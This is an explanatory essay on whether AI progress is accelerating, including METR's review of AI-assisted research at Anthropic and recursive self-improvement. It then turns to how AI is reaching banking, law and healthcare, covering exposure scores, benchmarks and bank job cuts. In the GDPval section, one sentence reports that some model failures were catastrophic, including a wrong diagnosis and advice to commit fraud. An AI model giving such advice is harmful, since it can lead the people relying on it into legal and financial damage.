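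Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of AI capability. It fitted straight and upward-bending curves to past data and checked which best predicted results it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The cause matters for forecasting because a new technique may give only a one-time boost, whereas AI that improves AI could give one that grows.

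Mythos Preview alarmed many people because of its time horizon on METR's measure, but Marcus points out that it was not far above the existing trend on Epoch's broader index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote in May that it was too early to tell whether progress was accelerating, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large amount of computing power might have produced the jump.

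Forecasters sometimes convert scores on Epoch's index into METR's time horizons. Among the models that METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate is an extrapolation from test scores, not a measurement of models completing such tasks, and it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of METR's trend.

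### METR's investigation at Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) answered Todd's question about acceleration more fully, at least for one company. Anthropic let METR staff examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews.

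METR estimates a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, on well-specified tasks in October 2026 compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

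Much of this evidence depends on models that the public can't use. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. Mowshowitz notes that one could still argue this from the public models alone.

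The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that the computing power used to train models did not start growing faster. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the rest of the public reasoning, which is that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted so long. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but it considers this figure very uncertain, and reached it partly by ruling out the alternatives.

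Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of the argument, and METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR worries about. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to know by exactly how much.

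METR (2026) had already challenged Anthropic in May, when it reviewed a section of the company's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do the research entirely by itself. METR described much the same situation in its November findings, with staff reporting that AI mostly helps human researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions.

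Estimates of how much AI helps each worker vary enormously:

- In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort.
- In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, and the increase in speed at 3 times.
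- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is of similar quality and no wordier, he calculates that each researcher's output has more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.
- Researchers at OpenAI said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7.

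Apart from the staff polls, these figures are compatible. Even a twelvefold gain for individuals could fit with a doubling for the company. If researchers spent half of each project writing code and half waiting for experiments, instant coding would only double the pace.

There are other explanations for the doubling. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that a faster rise in spending and other resources probably accounts for much of the speed-up, though they don't determine how much AI contributed. METR accepts that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger. It also accepts that the index favours tasks with checkable answers.

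AI research at Anthropic has more likely than not sped up, since even the bottom of METR's range is above 1. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up is less certain because the public has to rely on METR's judgement, a situation METR itself considers less than ideal.

### How AI could shorten its own timeline

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. If a company uses a model for some of its coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work, which speeds up the development of the one after it. The constant doubling times used above don't account for this effect.

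Small changes in the doubling time of the time horizon add up. If the next doubling takes four months and the rate stays constant, seven doublings take 28 months. They take 21 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, and 38 if each is 10% longer. Recursive self-improvement shortens the doublings only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Otherwise, that contribution at most maintains the current pace.

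Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic investigation, and writes in a personal capacity. METR's data can show that progress sped up over one year, but a year is too short to establish that the acceleration is compounding, with each improvement causing a larger one.

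Cotra also thinks that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the highest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Crossing it doesn't oblige the company to stop. Rodriguez describes the planned response as stronger protection against model theft and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company.

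The loop could break if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, if experiments need more computing power than a company has, or if useful training data runs out. METR looked for such bottlenecks and saw none that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of them changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Those 12 months also end in October 2027, well before the two-to-five-year window opens in December 2028.

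### Naam's objection, and what the trend's defenders can answer

Naam argues against the trend using tasks that AI companies gave their own systems. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment because some of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible. The horizons that forecasters infer from Epoch scores are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's, which means nearly nine hours in OpenAI's case. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

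This is the best evidence against a straightforward reading of the time-horizon chart. It comes from real tasks, and the companies that released it have little reason to make their products look weak. It also concerns AI research, the field where the strongest claims about AI are supposed to hold.

Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, whereas a specialist who knows the code may finish as much as ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this but argues that it can't explain a gap of 33 or 41 times. If the full tenfold difference applied, a factor of three or four would remain, which is about two doublings. Even the whole 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, a delay of 20 months at the fast rate or 35 at the slow one, provided the gap stays constant, which Naam denies. A bank choosing between AI and its own experienced underwriter cares about the specialist's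 time, so Naam's shorter figures may be the right ones for judging deployment.

OpenAI's data also look different at lower success rates. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is roughly in line with METR's trend.

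Both sets of numbers can be right if agents are getting better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. A software company may accept this, because a programmer can discard a failed attempt and run the agent again. It is a problem for a bank or a clinic, where most of the work consists of short tasks that staff need to get right nearly every time. It would also mean that 99% reliability takes more than the 6.6 extra doublings calculated above.

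The success rates vary widely by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its finished models. A single horizon for "AI research" obscures this variation, and one for "banking" would presumably obscure just as much.

Naam's figures are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, because they measure what AI can finish alone, while METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping people. A researcher who hands AI fifty short jobs a day may work much faster even if it can't be trusted with any long one. But the forecasts that AI will replace the researchers altogether depend on it doing long jobs reliably on its own, so Naam's evidence counts directly against an early date for that.

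### Chips, power and deliberate pauses

Progress at Anthropic still depends on computing power, though METR thinks computing power did not cause the company's recent acceleration. Anthropic uses more each year, and if that growth stopped, AI assistance would have to make up for the loss before it could speed up progress. AI can design a more efficient training method overnight, but it can't do the construction work that more computing power requires. Chip factories take years to build, and large data centres may wait for a connection to the electricity grid.

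The agents need chips as well. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI per day in October, up 62% in a month, and one researcher in ten used at least $23,000 worth. Usage can't keep growing at that rate for long without competing with experiments and paying customers for chips. Cheaper and more efficient models would reduce some of that competition. These limits seem more likely to slow the trend than to end it, and they matter more towards the end of the two-to-five-year window, when extrapolations require many more doublings.

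People could also choose to slow AI development. On 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. METR still found Anthropic moving at about twice its earlier pace in October, but a change of policy would not show in the data within a few weeks. OpenAI has moved some effort towards safety, and the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

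How much a pause delays AGI depends on what it covers. If one company stops training, its competitors will carry on, and the industry's best model may arrive almost as early as it would have otherwise. If every company stops training large models but continues to develop better methods and build data centres, they will quickly recover some of the lost progress when training resumes. A complete halt would delay the forecast dates by at least its own length. A one-year halt from January 2027 would move the year-long time horizon from July 2028 to July 2029 on the fast trend, and from April 2030 to April 2031 on the slow one. On the slow trend, banks, courts and hospitals would then have eight months to change before the five-year period ended.

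## Why are banking, law and healthcare named first?

The evidence for short timelines comes mostly from software and AI research, yet people who expect AI to transform work soon tend to talk about lawyers, accountants and doctors.

### What the predictions cover

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer" within 12 to 18 months, or by February to August 2027, according to Mint. He named accounting, law, marketing and project management. He didn't mention banking or healthcare, but his prediction covers much of both, since bank staff and hospital administrators spend most of their day at a computer. He also predicted that AI would actually be doing this work by then, not only that it would be able to.

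In the same month, Vinod Khosla said that AI would meet his 80%-of-jobs definition of AGI within two years, or by February 2028. Forbes India reports that he also expects medical and legal advice to become free once governments adopt AI on a large scale, but he gave no date for that. He said that IT services and business process outsourcing (the call-centre, payroll and other office work that companies hand to outside firms) will disappear by 2030.

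Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, expects human-level AI in two to three years and thinks it could make most current jobs obsolete, though gradually. Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported in April 2026 that he sees the work of lawyers and graphic designers already changing quickly. He expects the jobs of plumbers, electricians and teachers to last longer.

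Dario Amodei's best-known warning is about seniority more than profession. In May 2025 he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Mint reports that he has since moderated this position, though NDTV's *Anthropic Launches New Tool To Monitor Jobs AI Could Replace* quotes an essay from January 2026 in which he still expected "unusually painful" disruption. The warning would cover junior credit analysts, paralegals and hospital billing clerks, but also junior workers in other fields, such as copywriters.

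Law is the only one of the three sectors that Suleyman, Khosla and Goertzel all mentioned. They may have chosen doctors and lawyers as examples simply because everyone knows those jobs are difficult. In that case, the examples show how capable they expect AI to be but are weak evidence of which sector will change first.

### How researchers score exposure

Exposure scores offer a more systematic way to compare occupations. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged how much a language model could help with the work, using three ratings:

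- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
- **E2, exposure with tools:** a chatbot alone could not do this, but software built on top of it could.

Take an imaginary paralegal with ten tasks. Three are E1: drafting routine letters, summarising short documents and proofreading. Four are E2: searching case law, checking citations, sorting thousands of documents and tracking court deadlines. The other three are E0: interviewing witnesses, delivering papers to the court and setting up exhibits for a trial. Eloundou and colleagues calculate three scores, which differ only in how much credit they give to E2 tasks:

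- α = 3 / 10 = 0.3 (no credit)
- β = (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5 (half credit)
- ζ = (3 + 4) / 10 = 0.7 (full credit)

"GPTs are GPTs" also gives core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones in most of its occupation scores. Suppose the paralegal's core tasks are the three E1 tasks, two of the E2 tasks and interviewing witnesses. The weights then total 16, and β rises to (6 + 0.5 × 6) / 16, or about 0.56.

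These scores don't measure the share of a job that disappears. If all ten tasks take equally long and AI exactly halves the time needed for the seven exposed ones, the paralegal saves 35% of the working week. The firm may or may not then employ fewer paralegals.

About 19% of US workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed on the β measure. GPT-4 gave the maximum ζ score to jobs in all three sectors (accountants and auditors, legal secretaries, and clinical data managers). But it gave the same score to 83 other occupations, including journalists, so high exposure is too common to distinguish these three sectors.

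The ratings are also least reliable for the tasks that most distinguish these sectors. Most raters had no experience of the occupations they judged. Eloundou and colleagues found that humans and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where a rule or custom calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy, such as making decisions and counselling. Approving a loan, advising a client and telling a patient about a diagnosis are all such tasks.

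The ratings are also dated. The raters had in mind a chatbot that could take in no more than 2,000 words at a time, and many contracts are longer than that. Current models can read far longer documents, so some of the paralegal's E2 tasks might now count as E1.

### From possible use to actual use

A newer measure is based on what people already do with AI. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who work at Anthropic, combine the 2023 ratings with the company's records of how people use Claude. Their "observed exposure" counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. A task that Claude carries out automatically gets full weight, and one where it assists a person gets half. The scores are averages weighted by the time each task takes.

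If people regularly used Claude for four of the paralegal's ten tasks, automating two and getting help with the other two, observed exposure would be (2 + 0.5 × 2) / 10, or 0.3. The theoretical ratings are a fair guide to what people attempt, since 97% of the tasks in Claude's records were rated E1 or E2, compared with roughly half of all tasks.

Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, gives the scores for broad groups of occupations. The last column divides observed by theoretical exposure.

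| Occupations | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure | Observed as share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 94.3% | 35.8% | 38% |
| Business and finance | 94.3% | 28.4% | 30% |
| Office and administration | 90% | 34.3% | 38% |
| Legal | 89% | 20.4% | 23% |
| Sales | 62% | 26.9% | 43% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 59.9% | – | – |
| Healthcare support | 28.5% | – | – |

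AI could do as much of the work in finance as in computing, and only slightly less in law. It could do far less of healthcare practitioners' work, because so much of it is physical, which puts them at about the same level as sales staff and teachers. Actual use of AI is lower in finance than in computing and office work, and in law it is lower than in sales as well.

Individual occupations show the same pattern. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%. The most exposed healthcare job is medical record specialist, at 66.7%. Massenkoff and McCrory also place financial analysts among the most exposed occupations.

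Massenkoff and McCrory suggest several reasons why people use AI for less than it could do, including the limits of current models, legal constraints and the need for people to check the results. In their healthcare example, the 2023 raters judged that a chatbot alone could halve the time needed to authorise repeat prescriptions and inform pharmacies, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude doing this work. They think AI cannot yet represent a client in court.

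Data from one company's model can distort the ranking. Claude is popular with programmers, and Anthropic (2026) reported in June that computing and mathematics made up roughly 30% of Claude's use, compared with 4% of US jobs. That gap may narrow, since Anthropic (2026) found in March that early adopters favour coding while later ones use Claude for a much wider range of tasks. A bank that buys Claude through a cloud company, or uses a competitor's model, would also not appear in the data.

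Actual use of AI is probably still a better guide than the theoretical ratings to which jobs will change soon. The US government's forecast of an occupation's job growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, but it shows no such relationship with the theoretical ratings alone. This is modest support, because Massenkoff and McCrory also note that these forecasts have been little more accurate than extending past trends.

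The same data suggest that Suleyman's dates are too early. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users in spring 2026, a little over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. These respondents were far more likely than the average worker to have computing jobs, and they were predicting what AI would be able to do, regardless of whether employers would allow it.

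### Two tests of professional work

Exposure ratings rest on somebody's opinion of what AI could do. Two benchmarks test it by giving AI systems work that professionals have written.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations for OpenAI. The task writers had an average of 14 years of experience, and their former employers include Goldman Sachs, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis and Massachusetts General Hospital. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a report or spreadsheet, that would take an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared AI and human versions without being told which was which, though a model's style sometimes gave it away.

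Claude Opus 4.1 did best in that first round, in autumn 2025, when graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human version. Results varied widely by sector. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the best models came close to matching humans in sectors such as government, retail and wholesale trade. None of these is among the three that people usually name first.

A near-equal score saves less time than one might expect, because somebody still has to check the work. If an expert asks the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever it isn't good enough, the average time is

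T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the share of tasks on which the model beats the human version, and *H* is the expert's own time. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* was 109 minutes, *w* was 39% and *H* was 404 minutes. The total is 360 minutes, so the expert is only 1.12 times as fast with the model, even though the model works 90 times as fast as the expert.

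Even if the model won every time, reviewing its work would limit the gain to about 3.6 times. Professionals who must answer personally for their work can't easily skip that review. The formula also leaves out the harm a disastrous error can do. Graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis and advice to commit fraud.

These scores are now more than a year old. The share of tasks that OpenAI's models won rose roughly in a straight line, from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 39% for GPT-5 in August 2025. Extending that line to December 2026 gives about two thirds, which would make the expert about 1.6 times as fast. This is an extrapolation, so newer models could score well above or below it.

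The second benchmark covers banking and law but not medicine. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) worked with 256 professionals recruited by Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out a project, creating a realistic digital office with an average of 166 files, plus email, chat and calendars. They then wrote 480 tasks for an AI agent to complete in these offices. One banking task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a valuation model and a set of annual accounts.

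Vidgen and colleagues grade more strictly than GDPval. Each task has one to ten criteria, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. A language model marks the work, and its marks matched those of human experts on 98.5% of the criteria they checked. In January 2026 the best agent, based on Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks. The best scores by profession were 27.3% for investment banking and 25.9% for corporate law.

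Consistency was a bigger problem than the average suggests. When Gemini 3 Flash tried each task eight times, it succeeded at least once on 36.7% of them but all eight times on only 13.4%. Vidgen and colleagues argue that agents can produce partly useful work even when they fail. That seems generous for this agent. It met an average of 39.5% of the criteria across all its attempts, including the successful ones, which implies that it met only about a fifth on the attempts that failed. A manager would probably have to redo most of the failed tasks from the start.

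The scores are low partly because the professionals could test draft tasks on leading models and make the tasks harder. Progress since January is hard to judge. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a September study that reused the benchmark, warns that its scores and those on the public leaderboard are not directly comparable. The leaderboard lets models reason for as long as they can and gives them a newer set of tools. A higher score in late 2026 could therefore reflect a better model, a better set-up or both.

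Both tests leave out much of what clients pay for. The AI receives complete instructions and does the work once, without having to find out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval also excludes tasks that need personal data, which rules out real loan applications, case files and patient records.

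Neither benchmark follows a case or a patient over months, and nobody loses money, liberty or health when the AI makes a mistake. In a survey of 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, Vidgen and colleagues found that core professional work took up 47% of their time. Meetings, messages, administration and learning filled much of the rest, so even a perfect score would cover only about half of the job.

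### Is "first" the right word?

There are good reasons to expect AI to affect all three sectors early. Bankers, lawyers and doctors read and write a lot of text, and Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations that depend on writing tend to be more exposed to AI. Their high fees also make even small time savings valuable. The average task in the GDPval benchmark cost $361 in an expert's time, while using the model cost less than a dollar. The sectors also keep large archives of past loans, judgments and treatments, which could help train AI if developers were allowed to use them.

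But these sectors have barriers that others lack. A software company can use AI-written code as soon as it passes the tests. Lawyers and doctors need a licence and can be sued for bad advice, and banks have to satisfy regulators. Eloundou and colleagues point out that AI's usefulness to lawyers depends on whether they can trust its answers without going back to the original documents. If they can't, checking uses up much of the time saved, as the GDPval formula shows.

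Software has already changed more than banking, law or healthcare. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the early changes at one company, though an extreme case because it builds the technology. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. The company was also processing more contracts, so the effects had reached its legal work too. People's attention had become the limit, since even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

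The evidence therefore doesn't support putting the three sectors first as a group. AI is used more in software and customer service, and Khosla's dated prediction about an industry is for IT services and outsourcing. Finance can reasonably be counted among the early sectors. So can legal document work, but the case for courtroom work is much weaker. In healthcare, the case holds mainly for records and administration.

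Comparing whole sectors can also mislead, because every large bank employs programmers and call-centre staff, and every hospital has people who code medical records. AI could considerably reduce a bank's programming and call-centre staff before it approves any mortgages by itself. A forecaster who had named banking first would then seem right, even though most of the work that changed is work that airlines and insurers also do.

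## What has AI changed in banks, and what would AGI change next?

Barclays announced on 22 October 2026 that it would cut about 5,000 jobs, roughly 5% of its staff, by the end of the year. Around 60% of the restructuring affects support functions, including developers, because AI makes developers more productive and the bank needs fewer of them. ITWeb's *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (2026) reports that better technology for customers has also reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year. Language models have had much less effect on decisions specific to banking, such as who gets a loan, partly because banks had automated many of those decisions long before.

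### What AI does in each part of a bank

In customer service, chatbots handle routine questions about balances, payments and lost cards. According to The Straits Times' *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold*, Citigroup is going further with a talking avatar that gives clients financial guidance, such as what to do when a deposit matures. No employee approves each answer before the customer hears it, so the bank has to decide in advance what the system may discuss and when it must hand over to a person. Fraud, bereavement and disputed payments are the hard cases, because the customer may be upset and the right answer may depend on facts that aren't in the bank's records.

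Compliance staff check customers' identities and look for signs of money laundering. Software scans payments and raises an alert when one looks unusual. An employee then investigates and decides whether the bank should report it to the authorities. Most alerts are false alarms. AI can gather the documents for each case and draft a summary, but training it to make the decision is hard because banks seldom learn which reports led to a real criminal.

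Lending has been partly automated for decades. American mortgage lenders have used automated underwriting software since the mid-1990s, and card issuers often decide applications by statistical score, without anyone reading them. In those cases managers approve the scoring model and the pass mark rather than each decision. Larger or unusual loans still go to a human underwriter.

There is good evidence that software can underwrite loans better than people. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a randomised experiment in car lending and found that an algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit than those of human underwriters and defaulted less often. Its advantage was greater on risky and complex loans. The algorithm was conventional, so the result is evidence that lenders could automate more decisions without AGI, but it provides little evidence about whether a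 language model would lend well.

Language models add the ability to read documents. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, asked them questions about long credit agreements, the contracts behind company loans. In its *CorpFin* (2026), the best model scored 73% in August. The company has retired the test because scores had levelled off. A lender that relied on those answers without checking would still misread many contracts.

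In analysis and deal work, junior bankers use AI to research companies, build spreadsheets and draft presentations, and a senior banker is responsible for the result. In trading, computer programs place a large share of orders. Traders and risk managers limit what a program may buy and sell, and they can switch it off. But a bad order can lose money before anyone can review it, and a program trained on data from calm markets may fail in a crisis.

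Bank programmers use AI much as other programmers do, with a colleague reviewing the code before it goes live. But code that passes its tests can still disrupt a payment system that depends on dozens of older programs. Antony Jenkins, a former head of Barclays, told The Straits Times that he expects banks to adopt AI for many specific purposes over the coming years, but does not foresee AI agents running an entire bank.

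### A test of financial analysis

The most detailed public scores for this kind of work come from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), which has 927 questions on the filings of public companies. The questions are supposed to require the skill of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. In one, the agent must rank large American banks by how far their core capital exceeds the regulatory minimum. The agent can search filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator, and it has two hours per question.

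The grading is meant to reflect what would make an answer useless to an employer. Each question has a list of weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers", such as a figure on which the whole answer depends. An agent that fails a dealbreaker scores zero on that question. Otherwise it gets partial credit for the checks it passes. Three language models grade the answers, and each agent takes the test three times.

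On 29 October 2026 the best agent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.4%, taking about 16 minutes and costing $4.38 per question. The top score was 84.8% for analysing company earnings but only 34.5% for financial modelling. Vals AI gives two figures for the top score on a stricter measure that accepts only perfect answers, 50.88% and 55.79%.

Small mistakes in financial modelling can be expensive. Suppose a company will pay its owners $100 million next year and 2% more each year after that. Its value in millions of dollars is

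V = 100 / (r − 0.02)

where *r* is the discount rate, the annual return that investors require. At 8% the company is worth $1.67 billion, and at 9% it is worth $1.43 billion. A one-point error in a single input has moved the price by about $240 million.

Cost is unlikely to keep banks from using these agents. Ling 3.0 Flash Fin, a small finance model, scored 54.9%, slightly higher than OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, and cost four cents a question compared with Astra's $6.82. This also means that progress in general capability, on which most AGI forecasts depend, doesn't translate directly into skill at finance.

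Vals AI has since replaced the test with a new version, and by 25 November the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 69.5% on it. In Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), the same model scored 77.4% on building financial models in Excel. AI can therefore do at least some financial modelling, and scores depend heavily on how the tester sets and marks the task. However, all of these questions have a correct answer, and the filings are public. In a real deal, much of the information is confidential, and the client may reject a technically sound valuation. *Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows* presents a test closer to the job, built with 175 investment bankers, in which agents must produce a full set of models, slides and reports in response to a senior banker's request.

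### Job cuts: announced, forecast and realised

Bank executives now talk openly about replacing staff. Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, said that his 210,000 employees need not worry about AI. A few months later, he said AI had helped the bank cut 1,000 jobs by not replacing people who left. DAS INVESTMENT's *KI* (2026) takes both statements from the *New York Times*, which also counted 15,000 job cuts at six large American banks. All six attributed at least part of their savings to AI.

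The table separates plans and forecasts from jobs already lost. The Nordic figures come from Realtid's *Barclays skär 5 000 tjänster* (2026). Euro2day's *ΑΙ* reports the January 2025 forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of Bloomberg.

| Bank or forecaster | Kind of figure | Jobs | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Announced | About 5,000 (5% of staff) | 2026 |
| Standard Chartered | Announced | More than 7,000 | By 2030 |
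| Nordea | Announced | About 1,500 (5% of staff) | 2026–2027 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Forecast | Up to 200,000 worldwide | Within three to five years of January 2025 |
| Morgan Stanley | Forecast | More than 200,000 in Europe | By 2030 |
| Six large US banks | Realised | 15,000 | Reported in April 2026 |
| Barclays | Realised | 1,000 | First half of 2026 |
| Nordea | Realised | 1,168 | 2025 |
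| Handelsbanken | Realised | 457 | 2025 |

The two forecasts predict similar numbers of job losses, but Morgan Stanley's covers only Europe, so it implies much deeper cuts. Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed technology chiefs at banks around the world, who expected an average net cut of 3%. Spread over three to five years, that is at most 1% a year, which a bank could manage by leaving some vacancies unfilled. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected about a tenth of the jobs at 35 large European banks to go. Barclays and Nordea already plan deeper cuts than the 2025 survey's average, so the survey may have been too cautious.

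The job cuts made so far are small, and AI's share of them is unknown. Staff numbers at the six largest Nordic banks fell in 2025 for the first time since 2021. Danske Bank partly attributed two rounds of cuts to AI, but Danish unions say they haven't heard from members of any dismissals due to it. The head of Barclays, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, said that most of the bank's efficiency gains so far came from modernised systems and simpler processes, according to LBC's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs this year* (2026). He called AI "the icing on the cake". Barclays expects more than £1.1 billion of gross efficiency savings in 2027, but IBTimes UK's *Barclays CEO Calls AI 'The Icing on the Cake'* (2026) warns against attributing all of it to AI.

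Executives' explanations for job cuts are weak evidence of AI's role. Investors may welcome cuts more readily if they sound like progress, which would give executives a reason to overstate that role. Barclays had also spent more than expected earlier in the year, which may have contributed to its cuts. But Charlie Scharf, the head of Wells Fargo, said most of his peers were afraid to admit they would need fewer people, which would make them understate AI's role.

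AI may be affecting recruitment more than these totals show. A partner at the consultancy McKinsey told The Straits Times that banks are cutting their intake of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds. He leads the firm's AI business, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but he also expects banks to keep hiring some graduates because they will need managing directors later. If banks do make these cuts, the effect on total headcount will appear slowly, since new analysts are a small part of the workforce.

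### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, is the best-known lender to have replaced people with AI and then partly reversed the decision. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and satisfied customers as well as people did. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

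Klarna had also stopped most hiring, and its own workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024, largely because the company didn't replace people who left. This drop is separate from the 700 agents, since outside contractors employed most of Klarna's customer service staff.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again, on flexible terms and working from home, so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the AI assistant, and said in November 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at its launch.

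Klarna's early figures were good despite its later regret probably because customers' problems vary so much. If AI takes the simple ones, its average time and satisfaction will look excellent, even if it handles the few difficult ones badly. Klarna's experience therefore supports predictions that AI will take over most routine contacts, but not that a bank can do without human customer service staff.

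### What holds banks back

American supervisors have long expected banks to control "model risk", the danger of losses from a faulty or misused model. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they told banks to keep a list of their models and have people independent of the developers test each one. The testers check whether the model's method makes sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use. This works well for a credit score that always gives the same answer to the same data, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may update it without the bank's agreement.

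On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. It keeps much of the same approach but lets banks fit it to their size and risks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the regulator of national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The agencies planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

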